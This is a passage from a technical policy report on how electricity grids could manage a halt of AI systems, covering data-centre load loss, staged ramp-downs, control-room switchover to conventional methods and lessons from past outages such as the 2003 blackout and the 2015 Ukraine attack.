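The AER has also suggested requiring companies to be able to suspend, limit or change each bidding model at any time. That would make a halt easier to carry out, but companies should also have to keep sending valid bids afterwards. The AER comes closer to requiring this in its August bulletin, which is guidance and not law. There it tells market participants to have contingencies for the failure of a vendor's product, and it treats automated bids that the participant cannot check or adjust as higher risk.

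An operator or regulator could turn these ideas into a few specific requirements:

- Each large battery has a fixed daily schedule on file, which its owner can submit without the vendor.
- The battery's state of charge reaches the control room directly, without passing through the vendor's cloud.
- Home devices store a local timetable with random start times, and also return to normal control at random times.
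- Aggregators tell the operator how many megawatts would change if their service stopped.

Connection rules can also limit how fast demand changes. Under a rule written in Texas, some large customers who agree to follow dispatch instructions may not increase their demand by more than 20 per cent of their flexible range per minute. Applied to the 60,000 chargers, that limit would spread the 420-megawatt jump over at least five minutes, at no more than 84 megawatts a minute, which gives dispatch time to respond.

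Large utilities might get these terms through contracts. Stewart and colleagues point out that smaller ones buy more of their software from outside companies and often lack the bargaining power to have a product changed. They also warn that some suppliers may not last as long as the equipment they support. A rule that applied to every vendor would protect small utilities better than separate negotiations, and it would also cover batteries and chargers whose owners have no contract with the grid operator.

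## The loss of data-centre demand when AI stops

Halting AI would also switch off a large electrical load. In a single event in July 2026, demand from data centres in Virginia dropped by about nine times the 420 megawatts that the 60,000 car chargers in the earlier example could change. After such a drop, supply exceeds demand and frequency rises. Voltage also rises because the lines are more lightly loaded, as they were before the Iberian blackout.

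### How large the load is

Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which projects that their use will roughly double by 2030.

Only part of this demand comes from AI, and growth rates limit how large that part can be. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, demand from all data centres rose by 17 per cent that year, or about 70 terawatt-hours. Enlit reports that demand from AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent, so the increase made up a third of their 2025 use. If they accounted for the whole 70 terawatt-hours, they used about 211 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 24 gigawatts. If demand from other data centres grew by 5 per cent, the average for AI sites was 19 gigawatts. Both averages are rough, because ordinary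 data centres run some AI and AI sites do some other work.

The load is concentrated in a few places. PJM serves around 10 gigawatts of large computing sites and expects up to 30 more by 2030 (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026). In Texas, the large customers that ERCOT had approved used up to 3,352 megawatts at once by May 2025 (Gravois, *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024*, 2025). More than 90 per cent of the approved capacity was data centres and cryptocurrency mines, and the mines could keep running in an AI halt. A drop of the same size would be harder to absorb on a small island grid such as Ireland's, which has many data centres and few links to its neighbours.

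Computing sites use power steadily around the clock (ERCOT, 2026). Their share of demand is therefore highest at night, when other customers use least and fewer conventional plants are running.

### The Virginia events

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, relays disconnected the line correctly, then tried several times to reconnect it. Voltage in the area dipped six times in 82 seconds, never for longer than 66 milliseconds.

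About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load left the grid. Many of the sites had a controller that counts voltage dips. It typically moves the site to backup power after three dips within a minute, and staff must then reconnect the site by hand. About 1,260 megawatts left at the third dip and did not return for hours. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7 per cent above normal, and operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitor banks, which supply reactive power.

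A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, after a mechanical failure on another 230-kilovolt line. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power first. That raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to leave the grid. Total demand in PJM's area fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. Operators cut generation and brought the imbalance back within NERC's limit in nine minutes; NERC allows 30.

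In both events the sites switched to batteries and then to their own generators, which are there to keep the servers running. The same would probably happen if a government tried to stop AI by cutting off data centres' grid supply. The grid would lose the whole load at once, and the models could keep running until the generators ran out of fuel. Stopping the models requires stopping the computation, which can be done while the site stays connected to the grid.

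### Estimating the rise in frequency

A simple estimate of the rise is

$$\Delta f = \frac{\Delta P}{\beta}$$

where $\Delta P$ is the lost load in megawatts and $\beta$ is the grid's frequency response, the surplus in megawatts that raises frequency by one hertz. Official measurements from two events give approximate values.

The 2024 Virginia event took place on the Eastern Interconnection, the shared grid that covers most of the eastern half of the United States and Canada. Dividing 1,500 megawatts by 0.047 hertz gives a $\beta$ of about 32,000. The Texas grid is much smaller. In December 2022, faults near Odessa cut its load by about 1,600 megawatts and also tripped 112 megawatts of generation, leaving a surplus of 1,488 megawatts. *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs* (Conto, 2025) reports that frequency rose to 60.235 hertz, which gives a $\beta$ of about 6,300.

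| Load lost at once | Estimated peak, Eastern Interconnection | Estimated peak, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 MW | 60.05 Hz | 60.24 Hz |
| 3,200 MW | 60.10 Hz | 60.51 Hz |
| 6,000 MW | 60.19 Hz | 60.95 Hz |
| 10,000 MW | 60.31 Hz | 61.59 Hz |

Above a certain frequency, power plants disconnect to protect themselves. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a guideline for grid companies, explains that plants must generally be set to keep running below 60.5 hertz on the Eastern Interconnection and below 60.6 elsewhere. ERCOT uses a stricter ceiling of 60.4 because some of its plants cannot withstand 60.6. If too many plants disconnected at once, the surplus of power would become a shortage, and automatic switches might cut off customers.

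ERCOT has converted its frequency ceiling into a limit on how much load the Texas grid can safely lose at once. The limit was still 2,600 megawatts in October 2025 (ERCOT, 2025), but had risen to 3,200 megawatts by June 2026, according to ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026). If both limits correspond to a rise of 0.4 hertz, $\beta$ increased from 6,500 to 8,000 megawatts per hertz. The first value is close to that from the Odessa event, and the second suggests that the table is now somewhat pessimistic for Texas, perhaps because of new batteries.

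According to the same notice, a single disturbance could cause any of four groups of large loads to drop by more than 3,200 megawatts. ERCOT's slides (2026) list two of these groups, both in West Texas, at 5,438 and 5,914 megawatts. These figures assume that every site uses its full approved capacity, and in June each group was still using less than 3,200 megawatts. But ERCOT's assessment covers sites that one fault could disconnect together. An AI halt would stop sites across the state at once, so the relevant figure is their combined drop.

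### What the estimate leaves out

The formula takes no account of speed. In the first moments, before governors respond, frequency rises at a rate of

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

where $f_0$ is normal frequency and $E$ is the energy in the spinning rotors. If $E$ is 150,000 megawatt-seconds, losing 3,200 megawatts raises frequency by 0.64 hertz per second, and it passes ERCOT's ceiling in about 0.6 seconds unless batteries or other fast equipment respond. If the same load ramps down over an hour, dispatch can follow it and frequency hardly moves.

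It also assumes that plants can reduce their output. POWER Magazine points out that plants already at minimum output "have nowhere left to go". Plants are most likely to be at minimum output on a mild, windy night.

A large grid offers less protection against changes in voltage than in frequency, because voltage changes are local. The Eastern Interconnection could probably lose 4,000 megawatts of demand without a dangerous rise in frequency, but in July 2026 the voltage near the data centres rose enough to disconnect more of them.

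Losing data-centre demand can also overload local lines. Suppose wind farms in one region produce 5,000 megawatts, nearby data centres use 2,000, and the other 3,000 flow out on lines that can safely carry 4,000. If the data centres stop, all 5,000 megawatts flow out and the lines are 1,000 over their limit. ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads* reports that ERCOT has lowered some limits for this reason, so it has to curtail generation in advance. In the example, it would have to hold the wind farms to 4,000 megawatts.

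This problem can be more serious for a power plant built beside a data centre. If the plant's links to the rest of the grid are weak, they can't carry away the surplus power when the data centre stops, and the generators may fall out of step with the grid. NERC's guideline includes a simulation in which several generators fell out of step after a data centre disconnected and quickly reconnected.

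### How far a site's demand would fall

A data centre still draws power after its models stop, because idle servers use electricity and fans and pumps keep running. Cooling accounts for 7 to 30 per cent of a data centre's electricity, depending on the site's efficiency, according to Down To Earth's report on the IEA's analysis, *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The table illustrates the remaining demand at a 100-megawatt site, assuming that idle servers draw a third of their full power and that the power used for cooling falls by half.

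| | Normal work | Models stopped, servers idle | Servers switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 75 MW | 25 MW | 0 MW |
| Cooling | 20 MW | 10 MW | 2 MW |
| Everything else | 5 MW | 5 MW | 3 MW |
| Total | 100 MW | 40 MW | 5 MW |

On these assumptions, stopping the models cuts demand by 60 megawatts, and switching off the servers cuts another 35. The server load can disappear in seconds, while cooling falls more slowly because the building is still warm. If all the AI-focused sites in the world used 24 gigawatts, idling their servers would cut demand by about 14 gigawatts.

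An operator needs the actual figures for each site, which the owner could measure by pausing work for a few minutes during routine maintenance. The order should also make clear whether servers may stay on. If it allows idling at first, the servers can be switched off later, once the grid has absorbed the first drop in demand.

### What regulators have done

Regulators have moved quickly on large computing loads since 2025, mainly to stop accidental disconnections. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) reports that NERC issued a first alert in September 2025 and found that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads. In May 2026 NERC issued a stronger Level 3 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). Two of its seven recommended actions would help if AI stopped. One is for planners to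 find out how fast each site can raise and lower its demand, and the other is for control rooms to be able to give sites instructions directly. Grid companies had to report on their progress but do not have to carry out the actions.

In July 2026, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year and a plan for further ones by March 2027. The draft rules cover computing loads of at least 50 megawatts on high-voltage connections, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

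PJM's proposal would require large computing sites to stay connected through brief disturbances, an ability called ride-through. It would take effect in January 2027 and give existing sites at least a year to comply. The Texas regulator has also approved ride-through rules, but they don't immediately penalise a site that fails, according to Utility Dive. *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, 2026) lists ERCOT's proposed remedies for cases where a possible loss exceeds 3,200 megawatts. These include transmission upgrades costing less than $200 million, limits on new loads and real-time curtailment.

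A site that meets every ride-through rule could still deliberately stop its servers and cut its demand by hundreds of megawatts in seconds. A limit on how fast sites may reduce demand would prevent that, but PJM has not yet developed its ramp-rate rules. Until such limits apply, an order to halt AI would need to include its own.

### An abrupt cut or a staged one

The table compares the two for a loss of 3,200 megawatts in Texas, using the value of $\beta$ from the Odessa event. The staged version spreads the loss evenly over an hour and assumes that dispatch is always one five-minute period behind.

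| | All at once | Over one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Largest surplus | 3,200 MW | About 270 MW |
| Estimated rise in frequency | 0.51 Hz | 0.04 Hz |
| Time to adjust voltage equipment | Seconds | Minutes at each step |
| Longest time a model runs after the order | None | One hour |

The last row shows the delay that staging adds. If a government believes that a particular model is dangerous, an hour may be too long to wait, but it rarely has to use the same method at every site. A grid that can withstand the sudden failure of a 1,000-megawatt plant can normally absorb the loss of a 300-megawatt data centre, so the most urgent sites can stop immediately while the rest ramp down.

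Sites could also stop their models before they reduce their demand. NERC's guideline recommends that AI training centres smooth their power use with software, processor controls and batteries in the server racks, because training makes demand swing up and down. Similar software could stop the AI work at once, keep the processors busy with meaningless calculations, and then gradually reduce those calculations. Inspectors would need to check what the processors were doing, since power readings would not show whether the AI had stopped. A government that did not trust a site's owner might therefore prefer to switch the servers off and accept a larger sudden drop in demand.

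### A ramp-down procedure

No grid operator appears to have published a procedure for a general AI halt, but NERC's guideline contains most of the pieces. It recommends that large sites give notice of big changes in demand, keep a contact available day and night, and follow limits in megawatts per minute. An operator could combine these into a plan:

1. **Notice.** The government tells system operators before it tells data centres, if possible by several hours. Operators subtract the expected drop from their forecasts and cancel the start of plants they will no longer need.
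2. **Room to reduce.** Operators add up how far running plants can lower their output. Twenty plants producing 400 megawatts each, with a minimum of 250, can give up 3,000 megawatts. Batteries with spare room can charge, though their owners may have to send a fixed schedule because their bidding software is also stopping.
3. **Speed.** If plants can lower output by 100 megawatts a minute and net load is already falling by 30, at most 70 are left for the ramp-down. A limit of 50 leaves a margin, and 3,200 megawatts then take 64 minutes.
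4. **Order.** Sites in areas short of power go first, since stopping them relieves the lines that bring power in. Sites beside wind farms or power plants with weak links go last, after those plants have reduced their output. No single area should lose several large sites in the same step.
5. **Pauses.** After each step, operators check frequency, voltage and line flows. They disconnect capacitors or connect shunt reactors before they allow the next step.

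The loss of data-centre demand can be much easier to manage at some times of day. In the late afternoon, demand often rises as solar output falls, so other plants have to produce more. If the demand on those plants is rising by 50 megawatts a minute and data centres reduce their use at the same rate, the plants don't have to change their output.

Grid operators should rehearse their telephone calls to data centres. The May 2026 guideline notes that large loads were not registered with NERC and had no duty to keep a line open to grid operators. Without rehearsal, control room staff might have to look for the right person at dozens of companies during a halt.

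### The capacity that becomes free

Once the grid has absorbed the drop, it has more spare capacity than before, which would partly make up for worse forecasts. An earlier estimate put the extra reserve Texas might need in a halt at 3,700 megawatts. If demand there fell by 1,500 megawatts, plants that used to supply the data centres could provide about 40 per cent of that reserve. A modest fall in data-centre demand would also cover the 530-megawatt shortfall that the fallback forecasts caused on the tight day in the reserve example.

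The effect could be larger in PJM's area. If two-fifths of its 10 gigawatts of large computing load were AI sites, and their demand fell by 60 per cent, about 2.4 gigawatts would become free. Supply also tends to be tightest on grids with many data centres. In June 2026, FERC gave grid operators 30 days to explain how they would have enough generation for existing and new large loads.

Not all of this capacity would be usable. In the three-plant example, the line from plant A could carry only 150 megawatts, so power freed by stopping a data centre on A's side could not reach the customers who needed it. Stopping one on the customers' side would help them directly. A plant that shuts down because demand has fallen and needs eight hours to restart is also no help in a sudden shortage. Operators should keep some of the freed plants running at low output during the first weeks, when they know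 least about the errors of their fallback forecasts. This uses fuel, but less than starting additional plants would have.

The spare capacity also lets plant owners catch up on maintenance. They should avoid taking too many plants apart at once, because the halt might end at short notice.

### When the load returns

When data-centre demand returns suddenly, the effect on the grid is like that of several power plants failing at once. One manufacturer's backup power units move a site back to the grid over ten seconds by default, according to slides in a collection from NERC (2026). If 3,000 megawatts returned to the Texas grid that quickly, frequency would fall by about 0.48 hertz, to 59.52 hertz. If a 1,400-megawatt plant failed at the same moment, frequency would fall to about 59.3 hertz, the level at which automatic switches start cutting off customers.

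NERC's guideline also describes the risk that, after a large drop in load, an operator may shut plants down to restore the balance and later have too little generation running when the load comes back. After a halt of several weeks, many of those plants could be cold. A limit in megawatts per minute would then not be enough, because the operator would also need at least a day's notice to schedule the plants.

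Henry explains in *Large Load Risk* that the Texas ride-through rules already address how fast sites return to normal use after a disturbance. An order ending an AI halt should go further and give each site its own start time. If the halt ended for every site at once, companies that had lost weeks of work would have strong reason to restart immediately.

ERCOT's learned tool for large flexible loads trains on the previous ten days, and after a long halt those days would contain almost no AI demand. If ERCOT switched the tool back on as the data centres restarted, its forecasts could be far too low. Operators should add each site's planned demand to the forecast by hand until the tool has enough normal days to train on.

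## Switching a control room to conventional methods

Grid operators would have to switch off their own models as well as handle the fall in demand from data centres, and they should avoid doing both at once. If the two overlapped, staff who saw frequency rising would not know whether the cause was the lost demand or a wrong setting in a method that had replaced a model. If the government gives a few hours' notice, a control room can replace every model that acts on equipment before the first data centre ramps down.

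### Before the order

The inventory covers every model, but the control room needs a shorter list in the order staff will work through it, starting with closed-loop models. For each model, the list should give the off switch, a safe setting to leave in place, the program that takes over, and two named people on every shift who can make the change. The operator should keep line ratings, reserve tables and forecast coefficients on a local computer and on paper, because copies in a commercial cloud might disappear along with the models.

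The operator also has to decide who can accept a halt order. A forged order would be an easy way to disrupt a grid, so whoever receives one should confirm it by calling the government on a number already on file.

Stewart and colleagues recommend building safeguards into each AI system from the start, including a manual override that lets staff take over smoothly. If a model's confidence is low or its output is outside normal bounds, control should return to people or to a cautious rule-based backup, as an aircraft's autopilot returns control to the pilots. They also say that no critical function should depend on a single AI agent.

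The rule-based default would help to prepare for a halt, because the backup would run occasionally on ordinary days and staff would notice if it was broken. But it depends on the model's confidence being reliable, and a model can be wrong with high confidence in a storm unlike any in its training data. To avoid relying on one agent, Stewart and colleagues suggest either using several models with different designs or keeping the traditional control system as a backup. Several neural networks would protect against a bug in one of them, but a halt would stop them all, so an operator preparing for a halt needs the traditional system.

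### The first minutes

Staff start by freezing the closed-loop models, which means holding each model's last output while its replacement starts up. If that output is unsafe, they use the stored setting instead. The change to the replacement should be gradual. Suppose a model last set a battery to discharge at 80 megawatts, and the fixed rule that replaces it gives 20. An immediate switch would remove 60 megawatts from the grid. The control software can blend the two:

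$$u(t) = u_{model} + \frac{t}{T}\,(u_{rule}-u_{model})$$

Here $u_{model}$ is the frozen output, $u_{rule}$ is the output under the fixed rule, $t$ is the time since the handover began, and $T$ is how long the handover lasts. If $T$ is ten minutes, the battery's output falls by 6 megawatts a minute, which other plants can easily replace. Each frozen output also needs a time limit, because a battery holding 40 megawatt-hours would be empty after half an hour at 80 megawatts.

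Meanwhile, a second person confirms that the energy management system is sound:

- Readings change from one scan to the next. Frequency is never perfectly steady, so a flat line means that the feed has stopped.
- The state estimator and contingency analysis both produce new solutions, and the estimate closely matches the meters.
- A test alarm appears on the screen.
- A neighbouring operator reads out the flow on a shared line, and the two figures agree.

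Staff should watch frequency and the area control error throughout. If either keeps moving in one direction after a handover, the replacement is probably wrong, and staff should return to the frozen output while they find the cause. If the energy management system fails a check, they should stop changing software until they have repaired the system or moved to a backup control centre. A halt order should allow for this pause.

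### The first hours

Once the grid is steady, operators should raise reserves first, because the earliest fallback forecasts are likely to be the worst and reserves can be raised at once from a stored table. The extra capacity may be hard to find. Utility Dive, reporting on NERC's 2026 reliability assessment, says that the forced outage rate of conventional plants, roughly the share of capacity lost to breakdowns, rose to 9.2 per cent in 2025, having rarely exceeded 8 per cent before. On a fleet of 60,000 megawatts, that difference of 1.2 percentage points is 720 megawatts, nearly half of the extra reserve in the earlier illustrative calculation.

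Next, staff load the fallback forecasts, first for the coming six hours and then for the following day, and rerun the scheduling program. They also lower the limits on transfers between regions to leave room for larger errors. For example, if a region's forecast could now be wrong by an extra 1,500 megawatts, and 40 per cent of any replacement power would arrive over one group of lines, the operator should leave 600 megawatts of those lines' capacity unused.

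Finally, operators recall plants and lines from maintenance. A line out of service for tower painting may return within hours, but a dismantled turbine could take weeks. Each maintenance job should therefore have a recall time on file. Operators should let some work continue, such as repairs to a transformer that is likely to fail.

| Step | What to watch | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
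| Raise reserves | Capacity that plants and batteries could deliver now | A plant does not respond when called, or a battery is nearly empty |
| Replace forecasts | Actual net load minus forecast | Errors stay on the same side for an hour, or exceed the reserve margin twice in a day |
| Lower transfer limits | Flows after the worst single failure | The solver finds no plan within the limits |
| Recall plants and lines | Return times promised by owners | Several miss their time on the same day |

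The test of two errors in a day assumes a margin that covers the forecast error in 99 hours out of 100. If errors in different hours were unrelated, two would exceed the margin by chance on about one day in 40. Real errors tend to persist, so two in a day should prompt a check of the forecast but don't prove that it is broken.

If the solver finds no plan, staff can relax the new transfer margin, but not the physical limits of the lines. If reserves remain short, staff should begin the emergency steps while there is still time to ask customers to use less.

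### The first days and months

The control room will need at least one extra desk to check forecasts and telephone suppliers. Covering a desk around the clock takes five people working 40 hours a week, or four working 48 hours a week in 12-hour shifts. Longer shifts help at first, but tired people make mistakes. Supervisors should count missed checks and corrected instructions. If the number rises from day to day, the operator should borrow staff from other departments or drop less urgent work.

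Simpler schedules also reduce staff workload. Operators can change most plants' output once an hour, leave small corrections to automatic generation control, and postpone equipment tests and new connections. They should also agree on fixed power flows with neighbouring grids. A RAND study cited by Stewart and colleagues found that decisions can become misaligned when some operators have AI assistance and others do not. Neighbouring operators should therefore switch at about the same time, or at least tell each other when they switch.

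Over the following months, engineers refit the regressions and recalculate reserves from the fallback's own errors. Four weeks provide 672 hourly errors, and a margin meant to cover 99 per cent of them depends on only the seven or so largest, so engineers should lower it cautiously. Utilities also have to restart the maintenance they postponed and add the inspections that models used to make unnecessary. If breakdowns increase, or operators use more reserve each week when the weather hasn't changed, the temporary arrangements are becoming less reliable.

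### The blackout of August 2003

No grid operator is known to have switched off all its machine learning for weeks. The closest evidence comes from failures of control-room computers, which usually disable more functions than switching off machine learning would.

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from Ohio across parts of the north-eastern United States and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start to the network of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was responsible for overseeing that network's reliability.

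| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator gives a bad result because it has the wrong status for one line |
| About 13:00 | An analyst corrects the status but forgets to turn automatic runs back on |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarms stop working |
| 14:54 | FirstEnergy's backup server fails, 13 minutes after the main one |
| 15:05–15:41 | Three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines touch trees and disconnect |
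| 15:42 | A FirstEnergy operator tells the computer staff that the alarms have failed |
| 16:04 | MISO's tools are fully working again |
| 16:06 | The cascade of failures begins |

After its alarms failed, FirstEnergy's system kept collecting valid measurements and could still operate equipment. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, staff who know that their alarms have failed may be able to keep running the grid by checking screen after screen by hand. FirstEnergy's operators did not know about the failure, and more than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect a problem, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). A neighbouring utility called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy had no alarm or record of it, and its operator dismissed the report.

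Staff would know about an AI halt, so they would be much less likely to mistake an old forecast for a current one. They could still make that mistake if an outside supplier stopped its model without telling anyone. In 2003, FirstEnergy's paper charts kept scrolling while the pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading, and there is no sign that anyone noticed. A wind forecast that stopped updating could look just as normal. Control-room screens should show the age of every forecast and raise an alarm when one is too old.

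The backup server failed because the stalled alarm program moved onto it unchanged. A fallback forecast could fail similarly if it used the same faulty weather feed as the model it replaced. MISO's trouble came from a forgotten setting. Switching to conventional methods would involve dozens of similar small manual steps, so a second person should check each one against a written list.

FirstEnergy also lost automatic generation control twice, for about 15 minutes each time, with no apparent effect on the blackout. This suggests that a single operator on a large interconnected grid can manage briefly without a central control program, but it is little evidence of whether several operators could do so at the same time.

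Computer failures were only part of the cause. The three lines were carrying 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their emergency ratings when they touched trees that had grown too tall. FirstEnergy had not run a contingency analysis after a power plant failed at 13:31, and did not routinely do so. It had also based its emergency ratings for many lines on a wind of 1.9 metres per second, when the wind in parts of the area was no more than 0.6. An operator returning to fixed ratings should check what wind speed those ratings are based on.

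### How often control systems fail

Most failures of control-room computers don't cause blackouts. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 events in 2024 in which a North American operator lost some or all of its energy management system. In 27 of them, the operator completely lost the ability to monitor or control its part of the grid. None of the 42 caused a loss of generation, lines or supply to customers.

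With no losses in 42 events, the chance of one in any single event is probably below about 7 per cent, which is reassuring but does not rule out a rare disaster. The failures were also short, averaging 77 minutes from 2020 to 2024. Systems were available 99.992 per cent of the time, equivalent to about 42 minutes of outage a year. An operator can often get through 77 minutes on a schedule made before the failure. A four-week halt would last more than 500 times as long, and staff would have to make every new schedule without the models.

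The figures cover different kinds of failure. *Newsletter Issue 2 Mar Apr 2018* (2018), from ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that works with NERC, explains that operators report losses lasting more than 30 minutes, and that some involve a single tool such as the state estimator. In NERC's 2024 count, ten events affected the state estimator or contingency analysis. These events resemble an AI halt more than a complete loss of monitoring does, because staff could still see their measurements.

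Software was the largest contributor to these failures over the five years, and maintenance was also a main one in 2024. One operator lost all monitoring and control after it replaced a failed clock and configured the time signal incorrectly. Others lost the connection between two control centres, in some cases because a software licence had expired. Switching off many models in one evening is a large software change and could cause a similar failure even if the grid could run without the models. Staff should therefore remove one program at a time, repeat the checks on the energy management system after each removal, and postpone all other updates.

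### Manual operation in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers used the control systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies to disconnect substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) by SANS, a security training organisation, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information. The *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, an Idaho National Laboratory programme, puts the number of substations at more than 50.

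The companies switched to manual operation and restored supply within several hours, although the attackers had damaged some of the remote-control equipment. They could do this partly because their substations still had manual controls from the Soviet period, as SEJ's *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* explains. Two months later, a US government report still described the companies' operations as constrained.

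This is good evidence that people can run local networks for weeks without full automation. It is weaker evidence that a system operator could do so, because the Ukrainian companies delivered power to customers and did not have to balance a whole country's generation and demand. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outages were short and affected a small share of customers. A utility that has removed its manual switches would also find it harder to run its network this way.

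The attackers flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls, so customers had trouble reporting outages. An AI halt could have a similar effect if worried customers all called at once. Control rooms should have separate phone lines for plants, data centres and neighbouring operators.

### How an AI halt would differ

| | Ohio, 2003 | Ukraine, 2015 | Typical US control-system outage | AI halt |
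|---|---|---|---|---|
| What staff lose | Alarms, and for a time other tools | Remote control of substations | Monitoring, control or analysis | Forecasts, recommendations and some automatic control |
| Measurements | Valid, but staff did not check them | Partly unavailable | Often unavailable | Intact |
| Where it starts | One utility and its reliability coordinator | Three distribution companies | One operator | Every region at once |
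| How long it lasts | Hours | Hours, then months of constrained operation | 77 minutes on average | Weeks or longer |

The table gives some reason to be optimistic about the first day of a halt. Operators have repeatedly kept the grid running through failures more serious than losing their forecasts. In a halt, their screens would still work and they would know what had stopped.

The evidence is much weaker for the weeks that follow. During an ordinary failure, an operator can ask a neighbour to watch its lines or send power, and engineers from the software company can concentrate on one customer. In a halt, every operator would want the same help. The slow problems, such as biased forecasts and postponed maintenance, would also have time to grow.

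Today's grids also depend more on the weather than those of 2003 and 2015. Texas RE, the state's reliability monitor, counted 163 hours in 2025 when renewable sources supplied more than 70 per cent of power, up from one hour in 2023 (*2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection*, 2026). A bad forecast in one of those hours could leave a larger gap between supply and demand than on an older grid with mostly conventional plants.

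### Restarting a grid after a blackout

If the switchover went badly enough to cause a blackout, operators would have to restart the grid while the halt was still in force. None of the essential steps needs a trained model:

| Step | Conventional method | Possible use of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Find the damage | Relay records and patrols | Locating faults |
| Start a blackstart plant, which needs no power from the grid | Its own battery or diesel engine | None |
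| Send power to a larger plant so that it can start | A written switching plan | None |
| Reconnect customers in small blocks | Frequency readings and telephone calls | Estimating how much each block will use |
| Join separate restarted areas | Relays that compare frequency, voltage and timing | None |
| Return to normal dispatch | The solver | Forecasts |

Operators open breakers across the dead network before they begin restoring power, so that customers don't all reconnect at once. They also have to keep voltage from rising too high on the first, lightly loaded lines.

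The size of each block matters because a newly restarted area has few plants to absorb the change. With the 5 per cent droop described earlier, frequency on a 60-hertz grid settles lower by

$$\Delta f = 3\text{ Hz}\times\frac{\Delta P}{P_{running}}$$

where $\Delta P$ is the demand reconnected and $P_{running}$ is the capacity of the running plants. If that capacity is 400 megawatts, a 20-megawatt block lowers frequency by 0.15 hertz. A 100-megawatt block would lower it by 0.75, to 59.25 hertz, and automatic switches in most of the United States would start cutting customers off again.

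A district can use much more power than normal just after reconnection, because heaters, refrigerators or air conditioners all start together. A trained model might predict the increase, but operators can also assume that demand will double, reconnect one small block and adjust the next after reading the meters. They should reconnect large data centres late and limit how fast the centres' demand returns, as at the end of a halt.

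An operator that relies on a battery to restart other plants must separately check that the battery always keeps enough charge to do so. If a halt to machine learning stopped the battery's bidding software but left an old bid in force, the battery could sell that charge on the evening before a blackout.

NERC has written standards for restarting a grid from blackstart plants, coordinating that work between operators, and handling the loss of a control centre's functions. US regulators have also studied a harder case, in which operators must restart the grid without an energy management system or SCADA, the network that collects readings and sends commands to equipment. According to BIC Magazine's *FERC, NERC issue report on grid restoration absent SCADA, EMS*, the study covered the effects of losing these systems and ways to reduce them. The Energy Bar Association's *System Reliability Planning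 and Security Committee* (2023) dates the study to June 2017.

Restoring power after a blackout can take days. In 2003, parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rotating outages for more than a week. During restoration, demand depends mainly on which districts are connected, so forecasts based on past weeks would be poor whether they came from a neural network or a regression. Operators would have to add up the demand of the connected districts and correct the total from live readings, as in any restart.

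## Keeping and testing the ability to run without machine learning

Most control rooms could probably return to conventional methods today, because the old programs are still installed and some staff remember using them. A grid operator can lose that ability without anyone deciding to give it up, usually through choices that save money or improve service at the time.

### How a fallback disappears

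A conventional forecast can keep running for years after engineers stop maintaining it. Suppose they last fitted a regression when demand averaged 50,000 megawatts, and demand then grows by 3 per cent a year. Unless the formula uses recent demand, its forecast will be about 3,000 megawatts too low after two years. Staff stop looking at it because it is usually wrong, and somebody deletes it when the company replaces its computers. Hydro-Québec is at an early stage of this process. It still runs its older models beside its neural networks but expects to drop the older models.

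An operator that buys its forecasts may never have had a fallback of its own. RAND's *The use of AI for improving energy security* (2024) lists dependence on suppliers and vendor lock-in among the risks of using AI in electricity systems. An auditor should therefore ask to see yesterday's fallback forecast and its errors for the past month, rather than accept written assurance that a fallback exists. If staff can't produce the forecast within an hour or so, the operator doesn't have a working fallback.

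Staff can also fall out of practice. Stewart and colleagues warn that when AI takes over people's tasks, they may lose the skills and awareness of context those tasks require and make fewer manual checks, so that faults stay hidden until they become critical. California's grid operator, for example, is piloting an assistant called Genie to help staff work out how planned and unplanned outages affect the grid, which they have traditionally done by reading large numbers of reports, often under time pressure. If a tenth of the staff are replaced each year, then five years after such a tool is introduced, about 40 per cent of them will never have done the job there without it.

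Training records can show how many people on each shift have prepared a forecast or a schedule without trained models in the past year. An auditor could also insert a plainly wrong recommendation into a simulator session and count how many operators reject it.

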